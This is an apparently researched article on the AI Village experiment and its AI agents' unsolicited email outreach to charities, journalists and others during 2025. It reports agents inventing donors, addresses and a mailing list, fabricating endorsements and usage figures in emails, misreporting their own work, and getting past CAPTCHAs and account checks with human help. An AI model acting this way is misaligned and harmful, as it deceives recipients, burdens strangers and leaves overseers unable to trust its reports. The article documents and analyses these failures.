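# Unsolicited email and outreach by the AI Village agents

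## The AI Village and its agents' access to email and the web

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer and email account, pursue goals that the project's staff set. The nonprofit Sage has run it on weekdays since April 2025 and streams it on a public website. It became widely known through an unsolicited email that an agent sent to the programmer Rob Pike on 25 December 2025 to thank him for his work. The message infuriated Pike, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recalled the following May.

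In this setting, an agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and continues, without a person directing each step. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, memory and tools.

### Who runs the Village, and how it grew

Sage is a small charity that makes forecasting tools and a website called AI Digest, which explains and demonstrates what current AI can do. The Village is an AI Digest project. The Hindustan Times feature *Bot on earth?* (2026) places Sage in the UK, but AI Digest's funding appeal of June 2025, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, describes Sage as a US 501(c)(3) charity. Sage had three staff at the time: Adam Binksmith, the director; Zak Miller, who leads on the Village; and Shoshannah Tekofsky, who has written many of the reports on it.

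The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $550,000 for AI Digest as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, pledged $100,000 specifically for the Village, and the staff expected another $100,000 from the Foresight Institute. Compute and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month by June 2026, according to Binksmith in the FAQ *How the AI Village works*.

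Kokotajlo also supplied the idea: he had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal, and streaming the results. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* (2025) recounts that the staff tried the format with four agents: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. They built it to fill a gap in the usual tests. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (February 2026) explains that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions and do not show what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and an instruction such as "raise money for charity". The staff wanted to see how agents handle ambiguity, what they do when stuck, and whether they make things up. Such goals also lead agents to contact strangers, since an agent can hardly raise money or fill an event without doing so.

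*Introducing the AI Village* (Binksmith, April 2025) announced the project when the agents had been at work for a week. Binksmith dates the start to 1 April, while the project's dataset gives 2 April. The project has since grown so fast that accounts written a few weeks apart give different figures. The largest figures come from *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an article by Christine Kozobarich in the magazine *Asterisk* that was online by late August 2026. Kozobarich describes herself as an outside field observer of the project, though the AI Village (2026) blog has also published a guest post by her. In the table below, agent-hours per day are the number of agents multiplied by the hours they run each day.

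| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agent-hours per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Tekofsky |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 21 | Tekofsky |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | 40–50 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | over 60 | Binksmith |
| By late August 2026 | 27 | 8 | 216 | Kozobarich |

The jump between the last two rows looks real. By late July, the staff had changed the hours to 9am to 5pm Pacific time in the copy of their answers on the AI Village newsletter site, but had left the old figure of four hours further down the same page. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a memory file that the agent dated 13 November 2026, has the same schedule.

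### One cycle of an agent's work

Each cycle starts with a prompt. According to Binksmith, the prompt begins with basic information from the staff about the agent's situation, tools and current goal. Next comes the agent's memory, which is text it wrote earlier, followed by recent messages from the agents' shared group chat and the agent's own recent actions and reasoning. The model replies in a fixed format that selects one tool, for instance to click at certain coordinates, type some text or send a message to the chat. The Village's server carries out the instruction on the agent's computer and takes a screenshot, which goes into the next prompt.

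Binksmith said in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, that the computers are rented Linux machines and that the software operating them is a modified version of a demonstration released by Anthropic. Agents can also run typed commands directly and get the output as text. All of them use nearly the same scaffold, but DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so the staff wrote a script that lets it use Gmail through commands.

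The other agents need several cycles to send an email through Gmail's web page, because they have to open the page, click the button for a new message, fill in the address, subject and text, and click again to send. The process is slow. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile of one agent, lists 73,609 computer actions in 960 active hours, or about one every 47 seconds.

The basic cycle doesn't check that an address exists or that its owner wants the message, so these questions come up only if the model raises them in its own reasoning. During the first fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you message to donors in Gmail, then made up an address to send it to. Tekofsky reports that a human had to point out that debugging wouldn't help because the address was invented.

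### How memory keeps errors alive

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hours of screenshots and chat would fill it. So after every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to "consolidate" by writing down what to keep. This note is added to the end of the agent's existing memory, and a new session begins with that memory but without most of the previous session's content. At the pace of Claude Opus 4.6, this would happen about twice an hour. When the memory exceeds a certain length, the agent has to rewrite it in a shorter form. The staff do not erase the memory between goals, so an entry from one project can still affect an agent's behaviour in the next.

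Agents risk forgetting things they need to know. Binksmith mentions agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never post again. Agents can ask a search tool about past dates, and another model answers from the chat record, but an agent has to realise that it is missing something before it asks.

Kozobarich describes a second failure that is harder to notice. Within a session, an agent can check a belief against its log of recent actions and correct it. After the agent's memory has been condensed several times, only the conclusion remains, without the doubts that went with it, and the agent treats it as settled fact in the next session. The excerpt from Claude Opus 4.5's memory, for example, lists "key directives" including "STOP POLLING", which it attributes to another agent with little indication of the reasons.

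Her clearest example is from autumn 2025, when the agents offered an online benefits checker to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated it as evidence that their tool was useful, recorded this in memory as something to include in all future pitches, and told later recipients about a satisfied user that did not exist.

It is hard to tell how much of this the memory system caused. Tekofsky raises the same doubt about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had recorded a series of interface errors in its memory and then blamed the interface for its own misclicks. Nobody tested whether a fresh copy of the model would have done the same.

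### What made outreach possible

Every agent has a Linux computer on which it may install any application. When an agent joins, the staff also set it up with two accounts:

- A Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has an address at agentvillage.org. The account also works for "Sign in with Google" on many other websites, and some agents have used it to join Substack, Twitter and Printful, a service that prints and ships merchandise.
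- A GitHub account inside the Village's own organisation on that site, where the agents store their code. The organisation holds an access token for the hosting company Cloudflare, with which the agents put websites and databases online.

Some websites are difficult for the agents to use. Reddit suspended o1 as a bot within the first weeks, and Tekofsky notes that Claude models refused to tick boxes declaring "I am not a robot". With a working Gmail account, the agents could send messages without making that declaration each time, which may be one reason they did so much of their outreach by email.

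The staff deliberately kept supervision light so they could observe what agents do on their own. They announce a goal in the chat and then, according to Binksmith, post perhaps one to four steering messages a week. Until the staff introduced an approval tool in 2026, agents did not have to show anyone their emails before sending them. Recipients also could not count on an answer, as Binksmith says that today's agents often don't bother to read incoming mail.

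For the first months, any viewer could write in the agents' group chat, and viewers gave advice, sent the agents on errands and sometimes trolled them. Accounts differ on when this stopped. Binksmith gives the period as April to August 2025, whereas Tekofsky says the staff closed the chat midway through a contest to sell merchandise, which AI Digest's timeline dates from 26 June to the middle of July. Both dates fall before October 2025, when the agents began writing to charities, so the emails of that autumn and winter cannot be attributed to viewers encouraging the agents in the chat. Binksmith writes that the agents' strategies were "probably" their own invention, but he does not rule out outside influence, because the agents read the web and people can email them suggestions.

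### Outreach, footprint, detection

Unsolicited outreach is a message or post directed at people who have not contacted the agents or asked to hear from them. A reply to someone who wrote first does not count, even if it is unwelcome.

An agent's footprint is the traces its activity leaves with recipients, platforms and service providers, such as an email in someone's inbox or a sign-in that a website has logged. Detectability is how likely an outsider is to recognise from the footprint that an autonomous agent is at work. Attribution means establishing which agent sent a message and who operates it. An outsider may be able to do one without the other. An agentvillage.org address points towards Sage even if the text sounds human. A stilted message from an anonymous account may show that a machine wrote it without revealing who operates the machine.

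Being able to detect agents matters for any rule that treats them differently from other uses of AI. Suppose a law allowed people to draft letters with AI tools but barred autonomous agents that pick the recipients and send the letters themselves. The letters could be identical in both cases. Operators who respected the law would not run such agents, or would declare them if it allowed exceptions. Other operators would not declare theirs, and the law could be enforced against them only if a recipient, an email provider or an investigator could detect an undeclared agent from the outside.

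The Village is a useful case because its agents wrote to strangers who had no warning, and Sage has published a record of what the agents were doing at the time. This makes it possible to compare what the recipients saw with what the agents did. The Village is a poor guide to operators who try to hide, since Sage did not.

### What the evidence can bear

Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It shows that a behaviour can occur, but provides very little evidence of how often it would. Each model normally has one persistent instance with its own accumulated memory, so observers can't separate the model's typical behaviour from the effects of that instance's history. The agents also influence one another through the chat. Viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers, and people who follow an AI experiment for fun are unlikely to react like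 strangers who have never heard of it.

Joel Becker, who donated to the project through the funding platform Manifund, made a similar complaint in the comments on AI Digest's appeal. He thought the Village scientifically promising, but could not tell what to learn from it because the effective sample was tiny and the quality of the set-up was uncertain. The staff have since run a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold for four months, and Binksmith says they noticed no major difference in competence. This is some reassurance about the set-up, but it rests on one model and a general impression, and the sample is still as small as it was.

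Much of the Village's history is easiest to find in goal summaries, which are short accounts of one goal period each. Claude models wrote them, and AI Digest labels them as possibly inaccurate. This warning matters for email counts because the models could not see inside the agents' computer sessions, where most agents write their emails. The counts therefore rest largely on what agents reported in the chat, which is not always accurate.

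In 2026 the staff released transcripts of the agents' actions, messages and reasoning as AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* on the hosting site Hugging Face, so researchers can now check what the agents did. The dataset holds about 1.14 million turns of computer use with screenshots, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. It also includes a dated list of changes to the scaffold, which helps distinguish changes in the agents' behaviour from changes in their instructions. AI Digest reviews each access request by hand and forbids attempts to re-identify individuals. It has also removed passwords, blanked some screenshots that contained personal information, and withheld the exact prompts. For a disputed email, the screenshots from the session in which an agent wrote it are better evidence than any summary. They cover only the agents' side, so they don't show whether a recipient deleted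 the message without replying.

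## Outreach for fundraising, events and sales, April to September 2025

Between April and September 2025 the agents worked on four goals that required other people: a charity fundraiser, a public event, a contest to sell merchandise, and an experiment on human subjects. None of the instructions specified whom to contact or how. The agents looked for donors, guests, customers and participants on Twitter, by email and on any other site they could access.

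### The first fundraiser

On 2 April the staff asked four agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. The agents chose Helen Keller International, and later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors who could not give to a US charity.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the outreach. Tekofsky credits it with a donation page on JustGiving, a Twitter account, a public question-and-answer session, a press release and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to AI Digest's goal summary, the most popular material was a Twitter parody in which mosquito executives panic about donations to fight malaria.

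The agents had trouble sending email. Several typed the subject line into the address field and could not work out why Gmail refused to send. o1 spent six days trying to email one press release with an attachment. AI Digest's *o1*, a profile written by a Claude model, quotes o1 reporting that it had the right address for the Swiss newspaper *Blick*, but o1 ended its session without sending the message. Its memory still lists "the distribution of a press release" among the things the team had done. That may refer to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, but anyone reading the memory later, including o1, could not tell.

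When Binksmith pressed o1 about its fundraising strategy, o1 described three philanthropists and a family foundation as major donors, but none of them existed. When asked for more, o1 replied that it was not at liberty to confirm any identities.

The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984, or 28% of their $7,000 goal. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) names people following the project as the main source of donations, and a repeat in 2026, without viewers in the chat, raised only $510. Most of the money therefore probably did not come from strangers the agents had persuaded. Some of the agents' emails also went to people who had approached them first. On the last day, for instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed a user who had offered a donation in cryptocurrency.

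### An event in Dolores Park

For their next goal, the agents wanted to write an interactive story. After the staff hinted that this was a little underwhelming for a team of frontier models, the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter. The goal became "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person".

AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* counts only eight emails to venues in 26 days: one from o3, three from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four from Claude Opus 4. o3 led the search with a budget it had made up, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already negotiating with one venue when it learned that the price was $7,500. Other venues required permits or proof of charitable status, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). Oakland's public library had a free room but did not answer, so Claude Opus 4 decided that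 somebody had to phone. The agents could not speak, although o3 insisted that it could handle the call. A viewer offered to phone the library, then noticed that it took bookings online.

On 10 June, eight days before the event, Binksmith told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a public park. o3 picked Dolores Park in San Francisco. Claude 3.7 Sonnet advertised the event on Twitter with a link to a sign-up form, but the agents kept sharing broken links until viewers taught them to paste links instead of retyping them from memory. Two days before the event, eight people had signed up.

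The agents also needed someone to run the event in person. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people from the sign-up list, and both agreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had meanwhile asked on Twitter, where Larissa Schiavo volunteered. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls that she was "vaguely aware" of the project beforehand and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed her instructions 15 minutes after she offered.

The staff count 23 attendees and the goal summary gives about 25, both roughly a quarter of the target. The agents wrote the story, made the slides and the website, and promoted the event. The staff provided a livestreamer and settled the venue question, and viewers fixed the sign-up process. The number of guests who already followed the project is unknown, so the turnout is weak evidence of how well the agents could attract strangers. For an event in 2026, the staff gave the agents a week of an organiser's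 time and $1,000.

### The contact list that never existed

While the agents were promoting the event, o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that it did not have. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look the list up, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the file's contents.

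Viewers repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. According to the goal summary, o3 even reported checksums, the strings of characters that identify a file's exact contents, for files that did not exist. On 13 June Binksmith wrote to them that one agent had probably hallucinated the list "and then you all recorded it to your memory". Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours. That is at least 32 hours across the four agents, or four days of the whole Village's work.

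The agents believed that 93 people had asked to hear about the event, though no such list existed, and they eventually tried to rebuild it from their own mailboxes. Claude Opus 4 ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version also included the three venue contacts, and o3 later added some media outlets in the San Francisco area that had not asked to hear about the event. It is unclear whether anyone on the rebuilt lists received an invitation.

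Tekofsky blames the spread of the false belief on what she calls sycophantic agreement, and the sequence of events fits her explanation. Only o3 made the claim. The other agents treated it as a colleague's report and each wrote it into its own memory, so four separate records seemed to confirm it.

### Selling merchandise

On 26 June the staff asked each agent to open a merchandise store and compete to make the most profit. The agents had no money for advertising, and most of their attempts to reach customers failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed influencers at "influencer.jp", but the messages bounced, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a rival in the contest, wrote in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "securing marketing collaborations" in the same weeks, but the bounced emails make that doubtful.

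Claude Opus 4 published more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a publishing site unrelated to the British newspaper, where anyone can post immediately without confirming an email address. It wrote in one article that 47% of orders came between 5:42 and 7:51 in the evening, and in another that there had been nine orders in a single hour. In several, it advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. o3 went through the checkout, found no discount, and published its own Telegraph article saying so. Claude Opus 4 then presented o3's finding as part of the mystery.

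Some of these claims may have started as honest mistakes, since Claude Opus 4 was misreading its sales page and thought it had far more orders than it did. The exact times and the discount are harder to explain as mistakes. The articles were less direct than email because readers had to come across them, and there are no figures for how many did. Sending 25 emails to strangers would have put the same claims in front of people who had not looked for them.

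The goal summary gives Claude Opus 4 about 40 orders, o3 none, and says that Gemini 2.5 Pro never listed a product. All of this is wrong. Binksmith checked the store accounts and announced the results on 16 July, in a message that appears in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025):

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
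| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

That comes to $255 in profit on $979 of revenue, so Tekofsky's later figure of "$200 in sales" seems to be a rounded profit.

Tekofsky lists the merchandise sales among the agents' nearly autonomous achievements, reasoning that the chat was closed to humans. But the staff closed it only midway through the contest. Before that, viewers had solved CAPTCHAs for both Claude models, and one worked out that Claude Opus 4 could not open its store because the name was too long. Viewers also did damage by inventing market news about squirrels and subsidised bears, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped its own design to sell a bear T-shirt. Some customers also came from the chat, including one who complained there that the only size on offer had been extra small.

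### Recruiting people for an experiment

By September the chat was closed to viewers, and the agents had two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. They decided to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI. Claude Opus 4.1 planned for 126 participants and 90 variations of the material. The agents began to promise things they could not provide.

The staff intervened, and AI Village's *Research Robots* explains that the design would have misled participants by promising money, confidentiality and ethics approval. GPT-5 wrote a separate survey that promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, but never sent it. The promise of confidentiality lasted longer. After Zak Miller pointed out on 16 September that the Village is public, the agents replaced the promise with a warning that anyone could see the answers, according to AI Digest's *Design,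 run and write up a human subjects experiment*. It is unclear whether anyone had already responded to the old wording.

Accounts of the recruitment emails differ. The staff say Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a large campaign, mostly to invented addresses. They reproduce one message meant for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio but don't know whether it arrived. According to the goal summary, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote personalised emails to more than 25 professors at universities such as MIT and Stanford and got almost no response. The accounts may describe two campaigns or the same one. The agents used invented addresses again that autumn, when they wrote to charities.

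Thirty-nine people took part, 31% of the target. They were mostly men aged 25 to 34 with college degrees, a profile that would fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter followers better than professors. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to sort participants into 18 groups that saw different material. The agents never built the sorting step, so the study had no control group for comparison and could not answer their question.

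The agents wrote the recruitment messages and built the survey themselves. But the staff had suggested a simpler design, paid for a survey account that accepted more than ten responses, and reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers, which turned out to be the most effective methods. Tekofsky also counts this result as almost fully autonomous, but the staff helped a good deal.

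### Bans and CAPTCHAs

The agents' accounts had problems on several platforms. The record gives little detail about the reasons, and that detail comes from the staff, the agents or the goal summaries, not from the platforms' notices.

| When (2025) | Agent and platform | What happened | Reason on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | o1, Reddit | Suspension | "for being a bot" | Tekofsky |
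| April | o1, Twitter | Blocked login | "Suspicious login prevented" | AI Digest |
| May | Two Village accounts, Twitter | "suspended or inaccessible" | None | AI Digest |
| June | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Twitter | Suspension | Came right after it tweeted its password | AI Digest |
| June–July | o3, Reddit | Automatic removal of every post | None | AI Digest |
| June–July | o3, Hacker News | Lockout | CAPTCHA abuse | AI Digest |
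| By September | Gemini 2.5 Pro, LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter | Bans | None | AI Village |

Only o1's suspension from Reddit comes with a reason that mentions automation. o1 had been commenting to build up karma, the site's measure of reputation, so that it could later post about the fundraiser in relevant forums. It had not hidden that it was an AI, and one of the comments it managed to post began "I am o1—thank you for the shoutout!" Reddit may have acted on a pattern of activity, a complaint, or what the account said about itself, so the case can't show that Reddit would have noticed an agent that didn't say it was an AI.

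Twitter probably first suspended Gemini 2.5 Pro for posting its password, rather than for being a bot. Locked out of its Google account, Gemini tweeted at Google for help and included the password to prove it was the rightful owner. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that Twitter suspended it immediately. A person who did the same might also have been suspended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a bot, had more than 400 followers and over 100 posts on Twitter by the time of the Dolores Park event.

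CAPTCHAs stopped more outreach than bans did. During the experiment they kept the agents off Discord, and most agents failed any test that asked them to pick out pictures of buses or traffic lights. The Claude models were reluctant to tick "I am not a robot", but o3 ticked it when signing up for Hacker News. It had at first overlooked the box and waited an hour for a confirmation email. After going back to tick it, o3 failed an audio test.

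These barriers stopped the agents only when no human helped them. Viewers coached agents through CAPTCHAs or solved the CAPTCHAs themselves, and for the merchandise contest the staff let the agents use Binksmith's details wherever a store needed a human to verify an account. The sites then recorded human checks as passed for accounts that agents went on to operate.

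## About 300 emails to charities and game journalists

In the autumn of 2025, two consecutive goals each left the agents with a website that hardly anyone was using. Both times they turned to email, although neither goal included instructions to write to anyone. On 20 October, Binksmith asked them to "reduce global poverty as much as you can" and to focus only on this until the next goal. On 3 November, they began the second goal, which was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle.

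### A benefits screener with no users

The agents decided to help poor people find benefits they qualify for. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) describes how they listed programmes such as Medicaid in the US and Bolsa Família in Brazil, turned the eligibility rules into code, and built a screener, a web page that tells visitors which programmes might accept them. o3 built the core of a first version with 12 programmes. Claude Opus 4.1 built a second version with more than 15 programmes in six countries. It went online on 27 October and required a password.

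They planned to announce it on Reddit, with a different text for each forum and links that recorded where visitors came from. Grok 4 could not post and asked for a human helper, but none came. The next day Zak Miller told the agents that there might not be any helpers, so several of them tried to post themselves. Reddit's network security blocked every attempt, including one agent's attempt to register "a throw-away account".

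Gemini 2.5 Pro declared that the team was in a "Sunk Cost Trap" and ordered an immediate switch to emailing charities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted messages to the most promising ones, such as GiveDirectly and Code for America, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared templates for a second tier, including Oxfam and BRAC. By the end of 28 October, they had contacted more than 50 organisations. Gemini took no part in the emailing because its mail program had frozen, and it spent the rest of the week trying to send email by typed commands instead.

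Email was the easiest remaining way to reach people because the agents' Gmail accounts already worked. An agent that could not find an address could guess one, and Gmail would still accept the message.

The short deadline made the emails pushier. On 29 October some charities sent automatic replies promising an answer within five business days, but the goal had only two days left. The agents sent follow-ups one day after their first messages, with deadlines marked "TODAY ONLY", and wrote to at least 20 more organisations. By 30 October they had gone through every organisation on their list and counted at least 60 to 70 emails.

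### Connections Daily

For the second goal, the agents considered games about ordering historical events and matching colours, then built a clone of the *New York Times* game Connections, in which players sort 16 words into four groups. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* dates the clone's launch to the fourth day of the goal, 6 November. The agents then spent a lot of time waiting. On 10 November, after someone advised them to stop waiting and make the game popular, they began a mass email campaign that they called a "Chaotic Swarm". The summary doesn't name the adviser, but it was probably a staff member, because viewers could no longer write in the chat.

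Over five days the agents sent an estimated 120 to 150 emails to find players for a word game. They wrote to gaming journalists and influencers, but also to schools, technology publications and the wellness programmes of regional healthcare providers, which were unlikely to be interested. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to about 60 healthcare addresses and none of the emails bounced, while 6 of the 29 that Claude Opus 4.1 sent to technology and gaming addresses did. The agents drew up an "Email Reliability Matrix" and concluded that addresses beginning with "wellness@" were the best. They were judging recipients partly by whether an address accepted mail, which is little evidence that anyone there wanted it.

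The game had about 25 visitors by the end of the two weeks. On the last day, the agents discovered that the button for sharing a result copied the score without a link to the game, which made it hard for players to spread the game to others.

The summary makes the campaign look more successful than this by giving a click-through rate of 29% for the healthcare emails, compared with an industry norm of 1–5%. If the rate is based on Haiku's 60 emails, it would mean about 17 people clicked. But the same summary attributes 45–57% of the traffic to email, which is 11 to 14 of the 25 visitors. Some of those visits may have come from agents testing their own links, or from mail filters that automatically open links to check them. The 29% is therefore poor evidence that healthcare staff wanted the game.

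### How many emails arrived

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (AI Village blog, 21 November 2025) counts about 300 emails that four agents (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) tried to send over two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached a person.

The post originally said that the agents "sent about 300 emails", wording that Willison (2025), *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, quoted on 26 December. That version already mentioned the invented addresses and called it lucky that the agents' imagination "protects us as well". The staff later changed "sent" to "attempted to send" and added the estimate of a few dozen. Someone who read only the number in the first version could easily have thought that 300 people received unwanted emails.

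Both wordings are defensible, since Gmail does send a message to an address that doesn't exist and then reports the failure. The figure of 300 is better for judging the agents' behaviour, because they wrote each of those emails for someone to read, but the few dozen that arrived matter more for judging the burden on strangers.

The low figure is hard to square with the goal summaries. Haiku's 60 emails and the 23 of Opus 4.1's that did not bounce make 83 apparent deliveries in the game campaign alone. On the first day of the charity campaign, the agents noticed only three bounces among more than 50 organisations. There are a few ways to reconcile this:

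- An email that doesn't bounce may still reach nobody. Some organisations accept mail for any address at their domain and discard what they can't match, and others don't return a failure notice. Haiku's "wellness@" addresses followed a pattern, so some of them may have been guesses of this kind.
- The agents may have missed bounces, or not mentioned them in the chat.
- Tekofsky may have undercounted. She doesn't explain how she arrived at a few dozen.

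The totals don't match either. The two summaries add up to between 180 and 220 emails, at least 80 fewer than Tekofsky's count. Her count is probably more accurate, because the staff can look in the agents' mailboxes. Anyone with access to the dataset could check this by counting sent messages and failure notices in the screenshots.

### From two rejections to "deploying globally"

Heifer International, a charity that gives livestock and training to poor farmers, was the only organisation to give the agents a substantive answer about the screener. Kozobarich attributes the story the agents built from that answer to their condensed memories, but the emails Tekofsky examined suggest that memory was not the only cause.

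Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote to Heifer and received rejections from different representatives. Opus 4.1 understood its reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that its reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool", but the reply said only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Kozobarich thinks the rejection was probably automated, in which case perhaps nobody at Heifer had opened the tool.

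Sonnet 4.5 then reported to the group chat that Heifer had "declined" the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. This was the decisive step. The other agents had no reason to doubt a colleague's account of its own mailbox, and the follow-up emails of 29 October already cited Heifer in this way. Over the next few dozen emails, the claim grew:

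| Agent | What it told other organisations about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable" and had tested its loading speed; a Senior Director had tested it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the screener, and one or two more charities were about to |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer had adopted it and "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" |
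| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had "validated" it and was "deploying globally" |

At least one of these claims was based on a real event. The agent o3 had tested the loading speed, but Sonnet 4.5 credited the test to Heifer in an email to GiveDirectly. The remark about addiction recovery seems to have had no such basis.

Opus 4.1 is the most puzzling of the four. It had read its own rejection correctly, and its condensed memory included both that rejection and Sonnet 4.5's talk of social proof. The rejection was therefore still in the prompt each time Opus 4.1 wrote another email. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink" and suggests that the model held two incompatible beliefs without noticing.

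The headline of AI Digest's summary says the charities sent "zero responses". This appears to be a careless shortening, since the summary later mentions "zero substantive responses" and one polite decline from Heifer. The summary mentions only one decline, while Tekofsky found two, most likely because the model that wrote it had only the chat to go by, where Sonnet 4.5's version of the reply dominated. Screenshots of the two agents' inboxes could confirm this.

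The summary, which is part of the project's published history, also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsupported inference that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the summary. It may have copied the claim from the chat, or read the same evidence and made the same mistake again.

### Teachers, hospitals and testimonials

The emails about the puzzle game are a useful comparison because they didn't stem from a rejection letter or a misleading chat message. The agents had a working game with very few players and could have said that in the emails.

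According to Tekofsky, most of the agents began with accurate emails and started making false claims after about five to ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them from the start, telling the makers of the gaming channel Wanderbots that it had followed them "for years". Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were using it as a daily warm-up, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials from such teachers, along with invented user numbers. The game had about 25 visitors in total, so these claims about its use cannot have been true.

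Haiku's claim resembles the Heifer one. Haiku had been writing to healthcare providers, and at some point it seems to have started describing organisations it had contacted as users of the game. The claim about teachers may have arisen in the same way, since the agents had also emailed schools.

The reason the accuracy fell is unknown. An agent writing its eighth pitch probably has earlier ones in its recent history or memory, so it could start the next email from the boldest sentence of the last. Tekofsky doesn't give a count of true and false statements for each message, so "five to ten" is an impression from reading the emails. It would be easy to test with the dataset by marking the claims in each agent's emails in the order it wrote them.

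Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only recorded reasoning about the user numbers it invented was the note "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Pitches to journalists normally include the number of users. The agent evidently knew this and wrote a number without looking up the real one.

### Comparing the models

Tekofsky also looked at the agents outside the group of four Claudes:

| Agent | Outreach emails | Accuracy |
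|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | About 300 attempted | Most contained false claims |
| GPT-5 | 7 | False claims about Heifer and invented endorsements |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | Truthful |
| o3 | 0 | Unknown |

Tekofsky gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the title of "Most Honest Village Agent So Far" and answers "Maybe" to whether the Claudes are worse than the rest. Her caution is right, because the Claudes attempted an average of about 75 emails each, more than ten times as many as GPT-5 or Gemini. If agents typically start to embellish after five to ten emails, an agent that stops at seven may have stopped before reaching that point. Tekofsky thinks GPT-5 might have embellished as much as the Claudes if it had sent dozens of emails, and the same point applies to Gemini.

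Gemini may also have had less opportunity to repeat the Heifer story. Its email did not work from 28 October until at least the day before the poverty goal ended, so most or all of its seven messages were probably about the game. GPT-5 also wrote seven messages, and it did repeat the story. A fairer comparison would use each agent's first seven emails about the same product. Sonnet 4.5 would still do badly, since its false claims began with its first game email, but Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5 might look much more like Gemini.

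Truthfulness in one kind of task does not carry over to another. Tekofsky had considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most truthful agent in the Village until she read its emails. But earlier, during the merchandise contest, it had reported sending outreach emails and setting up Instagram and Google pages for its store, and a fan wrote to point out that it had done none of this. Gemini was honest with strangers but overstated its results in other goals.

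The staff expect that o3 would have done badly at these emails, but this is a guess because it never wrote any. When they gave agents fresh memories and asked them to set up a Twitter account or a personal website, o3 filled the gaps with plausible inventions, including a complete human owner, Alex Doe, for the website. The other agents didn't share this habit. o3 had also once announced, without checking, that it had won a public vote on its leadership, when 9 of 13 votes were against it.

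Even if the numbers were equal, the comparison would include only one agent per model. The four Claudes also read the same chat and copied one another's templates, so their 300 emails are closer to one campaign than to four independent tests of Claude models.

### Deception or inherited error

In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the staff had watched 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had not seen any of them state in its reasoning that it intended to lie, and then lie. The false emails prompted a more systematic search. The staff reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, and in February 2026 Tekofsky reported 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. For example, agents reported web addresses that did not exist or actions they had never taken.

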